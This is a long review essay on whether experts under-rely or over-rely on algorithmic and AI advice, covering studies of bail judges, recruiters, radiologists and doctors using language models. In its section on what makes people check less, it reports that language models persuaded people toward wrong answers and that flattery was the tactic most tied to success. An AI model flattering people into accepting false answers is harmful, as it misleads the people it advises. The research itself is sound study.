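Nobody in these experiments saw the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues defend this design by pointing to forecasts that take years to check and to hiring, where an employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. This is a good defence, but the design limits what the experiments can show about people who use the same system every day and come to know its mistakes.

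### Advice from real AI systems

A preference for advice labeled "algorithm" may not carry over to systems people use. Later experiments have tested this with AI labels and language models, and the results are mixed.

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) gave more than 1,100 online workers equivalent suggestions from an AI or from a group of people. Whether participants used the advice at all depended on whether they thought AI or people were better at the task. Those who did use it used it in much the same way whatever its source. If people give an algorithm's advice more weight on average, this may therefore be because more of them used it, rather than because each person changed their answer more. Zheng and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found no general tendency to rely on AI more than on other people in numerical estimation.

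The closest counterpart with a language model is Fu and Hanaki's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised 2026). They asked 87 students at the University of Osaka to read 30 news articles and estimate how much of each a human had written. GPT-2, an older language model, had written the rest. The students then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student. They gave GPT-4's advice a weight of 0.59 and the other student's a weight of 0.33.

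The two sources did not give identical advice, but they were almost equally accurate, with an average error of about 28 percentage points. The students' own first estimates were off by about 29. If the students' errors were independent of the advisor's, a weight near 0.5 on the advice would have been about right for both sources. The students gave GPT-4's advice slightly more weight than this and other students' advice much less.

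In further sessions in 2025, students gave advice from ChatGPT a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for advice from earlier students and 0.55 for advice from linguistics experts. The experts' estimates were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's, although the researchers had not paid the experts for accuracy. The weights support Logg and colleagues' suspicion that a preference for algorithms over ordinary people need not extend to human experts.

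People will also pay more for algorithmic advice. In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) offered participants help with the same kind of task from a ChatGPT-based detector or from other people. Participants were willing to pay more for the detector, even though it helped them no more than other people did. On articles written by the newer model GPT-4o, humans did better than the detector.

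But people can think highly of an AI advisor without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with a recent ChatGPT model or with another participant. They rated the model as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet average donations did not differ significantly among those who talked to the model (£25.80), to a person (£28.30) or to nobody (£30.40).

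This experiment can't show which advisor people gave more weight. When advisors suggested a donation, the model's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so following either one would have led to nearly the same decision. Besides coming from a different source, the model's advice was about eight times as long as the humans' and supported the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. Participants may have rated the model highly partly because its advice supported their plans.

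## The case that experts discount algorithmic advice

Most of the label experiments tested members of the public, and professionals often respond to algorithmic advice differently. In their last main experiment, Logg and colleagues put the same questions to members of the public and to people who work in US national security. Other researchers have studied professionals at work and found that many overruled algorithms that were more accurate than they were.

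### National security professionals

A government employee sent the survey to national security email lists, and 70 people took part, most of them US government staff or contractors. The comparison group was 301 online workers. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph from the earlier experiment. They then gave the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and that the UK would invoke Article 50, the formal step towards leaving the EU, before July 2017. The researchers expected the professionals to feel more expert than the public only on the sanctions and Article 50 questions.

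After first answering each question, everyone received the same advice. Some read that it came from an algorithm. The others read that it came from another person (for the weight) or was the average estimate of forecasters in a public tournament (for the probabilities).

The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave all advice less weight than the public did (p < .001), and the label made significantly less difference to them (p = .025). On average, they moved less than the usual 30% of the way towards the advice.

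Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, cite this result as evidence that algorithm aversion is stronger among experts, though they note that the professionals discounted human advice too. Logg and colleagues found that the professionals kept mostly to their own first answers and lacked the public's preference for algorithms. They did not find, however, that the professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than human advice.

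The sample was also small. Only 61 professionals answered all four questions, so about 30 saw each label, and the study could easily have missed a modest preference in either direction. All but three of the 70 professionals were men. On average they were seven years older than the online workers, and they competed for an iPad instead of $10. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the groups probably differed in many ways besides expertise. Not all the professionals were habitual forecasters either. They averaged 3.7 on a scale of how often they made forecasts at work, from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the public.

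Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. The two groups had similar Brier scores when the advice carried the human label, but the public did better than the professionals when it carried the algorithm label (p = .042 for the interaction). The advice itself was uneven:

| Forecast | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
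| Tesla deliveries above 80,000 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes, on 29 December 2016 | 1.55 |
| UK invokes Article 50 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March 2017 | 0.42 |

Someone who adopted the advice on all three questions would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. Moving towards the advice could still help someone whose first answer was even further off. On the sanctions question, moving to the advised 12% would improve the score of someone who began at 5% but worsen the score of someone who began at 40%. But the experiment had only three events, and if the sanctions had come a week later, the advice on that question would have scored 0.03 instead of 1.55. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that professionals discount advice than that doing so makes their forecasts less accurate.

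### Experts discount people too

Lawyers treat each other's advice in much the same way. Jacobson, Dobbs‐Marsh and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, asked pairs of experienced trial attorneys and pairs of law students to estimate what juries had awarded in real lawsuits. Each person made an estimate, saw their partner's and could then revise their own. Mathie (2016) reports in *A second opinion can be helpful … or not* that the attorneys moved 20% of the way towards their partner's estimate and the students moved a third of the way. Fifty-three percent of the attorneys ignored their partner's estimate entirely.

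The attorneys did know more than the students. Their first estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with nearly 7 for the students. But their greater knowledge doesn't justify giving a partner so little weight, because each attorney's partner was also an experienced attorney. The attorneys were better than the students at telling good estimates from bad ones, yet they would have been more accurate still if they had averaged their own estimates with their partners'. When the researchers made partners agree on a joint estimate, the attorneys' accuracy improved by about as much as it would have with averaging.

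No algorithm was involved, so the attorneys' reluctance cannot have come from a dislike of machines. It suggests that experts' apparent distrust of algorithms is partly a reluctance to take advice from anyone.

An older experiment links knowledge to neglect of a mechanical rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, tested people on the rules of baseball and then asked them which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 seasons. Participants saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team standing. They also learned that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75% of the time.

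Sieck and Arkes (2005) report in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* that people who had done well on the quiz used the rule less and picked fewer winners than people who had done badly, but were more confident in their answers. They could see reasons to depart from the rule but didn't know enough to do so at the right times. As with the national security professionals, the more knowledgeable group may have differed from the other in ways besides knowledge. The experiment also had no human advisor, so it shows under-reliance on the rule but not aversion to it.

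### Overruling an algorithm at work

Professionals often leave decision aids unused. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula for diagnosing acute heart disease that doctors in one emergency room used on only 2.8% of patients once it became optional. In a survey of US emergency physicians, 96% knew of a simple and effective rule for deciding whether an ankle might be broken, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. To find out whether following the aids would have improved these professionals' decisions, researchers also need to know how the decisions turned out.

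Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, had such data for 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (high potential), yellow or red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem, since the median worker stayed 99 days and spent weeks of that time in paid training. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, so the test was informative and at least some recruiters used it.

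The researchers then counted how often each of 445 recruiters hired someone with a lower rating while passing over someone with a higher one. Because a recruiter with few green applicants has little choice, they divided this count by the largest number of such exceptions possible. Suppose a recruiter has ten green and ten yellow applicants for four jobs and hires three greens and one yellow. Hiring the yellow applicant over the seven remaining greens counts as seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 40, so the exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average rate across applicant pools was 22%.

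Recruiters who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed about 6% less time. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more should have hired better workers.

Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely to happen. The researchers also compared workers hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants from the same pool who were hired there in a later month. Greens first passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red hires, and yellows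 stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow hires, though that estimate was imprecise. The researchers knew the hourly output of a quarter of the workers and found no sign in that group that exceptions produced faster workers.

This is good evidence that many of the exceptions were mistakes, at least if the aim was to keep workers longer. It may not apply to jobs where a recruiter's impressions are more useful. The recruiters also usually did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors.

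Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial, and many of them see an algorithm's recommendation first. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, based on facts such as age and criminal record. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They did not ignore the algorithm, however, since release rates fell by 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

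A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them reoffend, so a fair comparison has to separate skill from leniency. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done, but the court's shift system assigned judges to cases almost at random. The researchers could therefore estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges.

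Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

These better judges had about as many years of experience as the others. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar, which suggests that they made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime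 while on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This profile is tentative because 10% of 62 judges is only about six people.

The judges had little time to gather facts themselves. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Even so, the results partly answer Grove and Meehl's open question of whether experts' sound corrections outweigh their errors. The corrections outweighed the errors for a few judges but not for most.

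Like the baseball experiment, the studies of recruiters and judges lacked a human advisor for comparison. But they do show professionals under-relying on an algorithm over several years in decisions that affect real people, which an experiment with a photograph cannot show.

### Taking the advice and gaining nothing

An expert may also accept some of an algorithm's advice and be no better off. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023 and revised in August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image. At other times they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, did not have the clinical history. Few chest conditions have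 a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, although seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the predictions were confident and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain. The AI also helped when the radiologists were unsure themselves, but made them less accurate when they were already confident.

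Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. With that error alone, the radiologists would still have benefited from the AI, but less than they could have. They also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same image.

Experts who treat an AI's opinion as separate evidence can become overconfident when both opinions rest on the same information. Suppose a disease is present in half of patients, and a radiologist and an AI both put its probability at 80% because of the same shadow on the X-ray. The AI has added nothing, so the probability should stay at 80%. If the radiologist treats the two opinions as separate evidence, the shadow is counted twice, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1 and raises the probability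 to 94%.

Urging experts to trust the algorithm more would therefore not solve the problem, because someone who gives it more weight may also double-count more. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence". In an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, he and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar proposal, that AI systems and radiologists should have clearly separate roles (RSNA, 2025).

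### Years of experience

These studies compare professionals with an algorithm or with each other, but seldom compare beginners with veterans. Allen and Choudhury made that comparison at a large Indian technology company, where 154 IT support workers with up to 15 years' experience tested a tool for fixing technical problems. The company had more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. The tool listed the instructions most likely to solve a worker's problem. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though the workers did not know this. After the worker chose a set of instructions and checked the settings, the tool carried out the fix.

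Each worker had four hours to solve a set of problems, usually four by hand and near-identical versions of those four with the tool. Overall, the tool made no detectable difference to how many they solved. But workers with moderate experience solved significantly more with it, while the most experienced did about as well either way and the least experienced did worse with it.

Allen and Choudhury explain this pattern by proposing that experience makes people better at judging whether a suggestion is right, quickly at first and then more slowly, but also more reluctant to accept suggestions. People with moderate experience therefore benefit most from the tool. Usage records fit this account, since both beginners and veterans tended to ignore correct suggestions. In interviews, beginners seemed not to know how to assess the suggestions, while veterans believed they understood the company's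 systems better than the tool did.

The company could not assign experience at random, and it gave different problems to junior, middle and senior staff. To address this, Allen and Choudhury compared each worker's results with and without the tool. They also found the same pattern among middle-level staff alone, who all drew from the same pool of problems. The participants were volunteers, strongly encouraged by their managers, and had only an hour's training. After a few months of using the tool, veterans might come to trust it, or they might find better reasons to distrust it.

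### Why experts hold back

Overconfidence is the explanation with the most direct support. In a study that Sieck and Arkes describe, financial analysts who were more confident in their own forecasts relied less on a decision aid. That is only a correlation, so Sieck and Arkes tried to change people's confidence to see whether their use of an aid also changed. Participants used five facts about a person to judge whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look up the prediction of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They were highly overconfident and less accurate than the equation.

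Feedback comparing participants' confidence with their accuracy reduced their overconfidence, but only after a first version was strengthened. Telling them the right answers as they went along did not reduce it. Participants who received the stronger feedback also consulted the equation more and made better judgments. Overconfidence therefore seems to cause at least some neglect of algorithms, although the task was not one that anyone does professionally.

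Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found that most were far too sure of themselves. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. But Friedman notes that the general public has the same biases. Overconfidence can explain why experts take too little advice, but it can explain why they take less than other people only if experts are more overconfident or overconfidence affects them more. The baseball experiment suggests that this is so, but the attorneys' case is less clear because they really were better than the students.

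Experts sometimes hold back because they know something the algorithm does not. The radiologists' clinical histories made them more accurate, and the best bail judges seem to have used facts that were missing from the risk score. The trouble is that the other judges had access to the same kinds of facts and did worse by using them. Having extra information gives experts a reason to overrule an algorithm, but most of these judges could not tell when the reason was good enough. (Whether a particular override is justified depends on more than the average record.)

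Experts may also feel that an algorithm threatens their standing. Sieck and Arkes suggest that an auditor who sees rating bonds as part of the job may consider it a dereliction of duty to leave the task to an equation. This is plausible and fits Meehl's account of his colleagues, but these studies offer little direct evidence for it. The IT workers told interviewers that they did not fear for their jobs and that they welcomed a tool that took over menial tasks. The veterans among them still rejected its suggestions, so experts can reject algorithmic advice without fearing replacement.

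Those veterans did mention accountability. They felt more responsible than their junior colleagues did for any unintended consequences of accepting the tool's advice. A senior engineer who runs the wrong fix on a live server may have to answer for the damage, even if the tool suggested the fix.

Yet accountability can also push professionals towards an algorithm. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions that judges made with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article about this research, that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation gives judges some protection if a released defendant commits a crime, because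 they can point out that they followed it. The effect of accountability therefore seems to depend on whether people expect more blame for following the algorithm or for overruling it.

Colleagues may also think less of people who use AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found in four experiments with 4,439 participants that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way. Experts whose reputations rest on their judgment may have more to lose from this than beginners, but the experiments were not designed to compare the two groups. A social penalty is most likely to matter when colleagues can see who used the AI. It cannot explain the results for the national security professionals, who answered an online survey, or for the attorneys, who discounted advice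 from other attorneys.

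## The case that experts follow AI advice too readily

The recruiters and bail judges overruled algorithms that were usually more accurate than they were, so those studies show little about what experts do when an algorithm is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals AI advice that contained errors. Many followed it, including experienced specialists, some of whom thought less of advice when they believed it came from an AI.

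### Two forms of automation bias

People who rely too much on an automated aid may accept a wrong recommendation, like a doctor who prescribes antibiotics because a program has mistaken heart failure for pneumonia. They may also miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Researchers call both errors automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research, from which it later spread to medicine.

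Experts find it harder to guard against an AI's omissions than its wrong recommendations, because an omission leaves them no recommendation to question. According to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists typically caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Their eyes also settled less often and for less time in these cases. They seem to have searched less carefully, which is a different failure from spotting a cancer and then deferring to the AI.

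### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

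The radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label (p = .001), while the other physicians did not. The label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. In the two cases that came with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both and 28% got both right, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians.

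The experiment shows that experts can rate an AI's advice lower without using it less. Every X-ray came with advice, so the experiment does not measure how many of their mistakes the physicians would have made alone.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

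| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably. When the AI suggested too high a grade, the inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The groups were small, and the AI was wrong 30% of the time, which is more often than a good aid would be, so the results do not show how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

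A pilot study from the same year, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found a similar gap. Radiologists were correct 78% of the time after correct suggestions and 28% of the time after wrong ones. Overall, though, they were correct slightly more often when they consulted the AI (65%) than when they did not (61%).

### Doctors using language models

Unlike a suggested grade, a language model can generate arguments for a diagnosis and respond to questions about it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according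 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors whose recommendations had no errors, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the first group scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

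In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US hospital clinicians to treat patients who were short of breath, first without AI and then with a conventional prediction model. For conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time after seeing its prediction. Physicians' accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, while that of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less medical training, fell by 18. The wrong predictions therefore made treatment decisions worse, although clinicians might have made most of their errors anyway.

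Doctors sometimes make the same error as an AI because the case is misleading, even when they can't see the AI's advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by having an AI assistant diagnose every case, whether or not the doctor could see its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 56% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 39% of the time if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant's help, compared with 62% without it.

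Language models can also help doctors overall while leading them into some mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

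Physicians gave up correct answers much more often when they thought a source supported the model. When the model was wrong and a physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

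### Distrusting the advice and following it anyway

Gaube and colleagues were surprised that the radiologists' lower ratings of the AI advice did not affect how much they relied on it. They suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to matter, or that radiologists reported the opinion they thought they should have. Their more interesting explanation is that a suggested diagnosis works as an anchor. Someone who reads "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray will tend to look for signs of pneumonia and will find some, whatever they think of the AI, unless their doubts lead them to look for something else.

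Doubting advice does not give a person a better answer, either, and physicians in that experiment often followed wrong advice while feeling less confident in the result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a similar finding from outside medicine, in a study where 77 people worked with a language model that supplied plausible misinformation. Participants who relied on it too much sometimes hesitated over a false claim and then accepted it.

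Professionals may also follow an AI they distrust because others could later hold a disagreement against them. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 study of chest X-rays, found that wrong AI results misled radiologists more when they believed the results would stay in the patient's file than when they believed the results would be deleted. This fits Albright's account of bail judges who use a recommendation to protect themselves from blame. Experts' stated trust in an AI is a poor predictor of whether they will catch its mistakes.

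### What makes people check less

Many researchers suspect that people check less when an AI writes well. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The nearest evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed some of them with a language model. Conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct. However, a conversation adds more than fluency, because the model can also reply to objections and flatter people. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The participants in the first experiment were also undergraduates, who had less knowledge to draw on than specialists would.

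Longer explanations can make people agree with AI advice more without making them better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. In one comparison, people using the richer interface followed more of the right advice (77%, up from 68%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35%, down from 44%). *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from a language model removed much of its benefit to doctors, and that adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. Long arguments also take longer to verify, and people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

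The evidence that time pressure makes people follow AI advice more readily is weaker than one might expect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that people skip verification more often when they have a lot on their minds. Shaw and Nave tested a time limit directly by giving 485 people short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult ChatGPT, which sometimes gave that wrong answer. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 72% of the time when they had 30 seconds per problem and 75% of the time when they had no limit. The limit made people less accurate but no more likely to follow wrong answers from ChatGPT, perhaps because they did little checking even without a limit.

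Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to make their AI credible, but they had no group that began with errors, so the effect of those first ten suggestions is unknown. Jones and colleagues did vary the AI's record. Participants who had seen a model give four right answers moved further towards its next answer than those who had seen two right and two wrong (p = .026), and the model could persuade them even when that next answer was false. A good record helped language models more than it helped human advisors. But people trusted the models from the start, and trust fell mainly when the models made mistakes, so a run of correct answers may preserve trust more than it increases it.

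A model's track record matters only if people learn whether its answers were right. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, consistently accurate models persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate models persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%. Experts may be better at spotting errors unaided, but they also often get feedback late or never.

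### Countermeasures and their costs

An obvious precaution is for experts to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a trial with 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians who judged first scored about 9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient (p = .026).

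The AI in this trial outperformed most of the physicians, so anything that made them keep their own views was likely to lower their scores. The researchers planted no AI errors, although a first judgment is meant to guard against them. Recording a judgment preserves a second opinion, but it does not stop people from abandoning that opinion. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and they still gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one about a third of the time.

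In the trial, physicians who judged the case before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into it along with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but the transcripts suggest that it did not. An expert who wants an independent check should therefore keep their own view out of the prompt.

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To trust or to think* that these "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People most disliked the designs that worked best, which makes them hard to keep in use. Warnings are much less of a burden, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not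 work.

Making advice quicker to check may be more promising than adding written reasoning. In the 2023 chest X-ray study, radiologists performed better when the AI drew a box around the suspicious region, whether its advice was right or wrong. The box shows them exactly where to look, while written reasoning may only give them more claims to accept.

The AI can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with half of their clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. When the model abstained, their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% for clinicians working alone. They avoided unnecessary treatments more often than they did alone, but they missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% alone.

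When the AI gave no prediction, the clinicians seem to have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Those who had used clinical decision aids before recovered fully, though this was an exploratory result. The test also made abstention look better than it would in practice, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction, while a real system would show some.

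Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 members of the public made eight personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it twice. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, earlier abstention raised acceptance of this advice from 38% to 53%. Among the rest, acceptance was slightly lower with abstention (68%) than without it (73%).

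Abstention mostly prevented a decline in how much advice self-rated experts accepted. Those who received advice every time accepted less of it as the experiment went on, apparently because weighing each recommendation was tiring. Those whose AI sometimes abstained reported less mental effort. All of the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. If an AI makes mistakes, however, abstention could make self-rated experts more likely to follow its bad advice, particularly if they assume that a system that sometimes abstains must be right when it does give advice.

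### Why experts can look both stubborn and deferential

The timing of the advice explains part of the conflict. The national security professionals and trial attorneys who discounted advice had already given an answer, and people tend to defend their answers. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study saw the advice before answering. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually consult a colleague after reviewing a case themselves, whereas an AI's suggestion may be there from the start. But timing cannot explain everything, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still often deferred to the advice.

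Wrong advice also does more harm on difficult cases. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, physicians did fairly well on one X-ray whatever the advice, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more on X-rays that involved known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart. Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Experts may have little basis for rejecting bad advice unless they already know the answer. That would also explain how radiologists can give an AI's probabilities too little weight on average and still repeat some of its mistakes.

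The share of wrong advice may matter most, because it determines which mistakes researchers can observe. People who receive only good advice can err only by rejecting it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians who had it were relying too little on a model that was mostly right. If the researchers had planted errors in the model's advice, the same physicians might have appeared to trust it too much.

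Chanda and colleagues measured under-reliance and over-reliance in the same physicians. Those who had been wrong adopted the model's right answer 64% of the time, and those who had been right resisted its wrong answer 65% of the time, so they under-relied and over-relied at about the same rate. In the mammography pilot, radiologists were mistaken in 23% of the cases where they agreed with the AI and 70% of the cases where they disagreed with it.

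Whether experts should follow AI advice more often depends on how often it is right. With the richer interface in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often. Because the AI was right three quarters of the time, they correctly followed or overrode about 5 more pieces of advice in every 100. If it had been right only a quarter of the time, the same change in behaviour would have meant about 4 fewer.

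## Which conditions produce aversion and which produce appreciation

People avoid algorithms in some experiments and prefer them in others. The results may conflict because researchers studied different tasks, people or measures, or because attitudes have changed over time. Several recent meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, help to test these explanations. They find a small average preference for humans over AI, but results vary so widely that the average is of little use for predicting what people will prefer in a particular situation.

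### The average result

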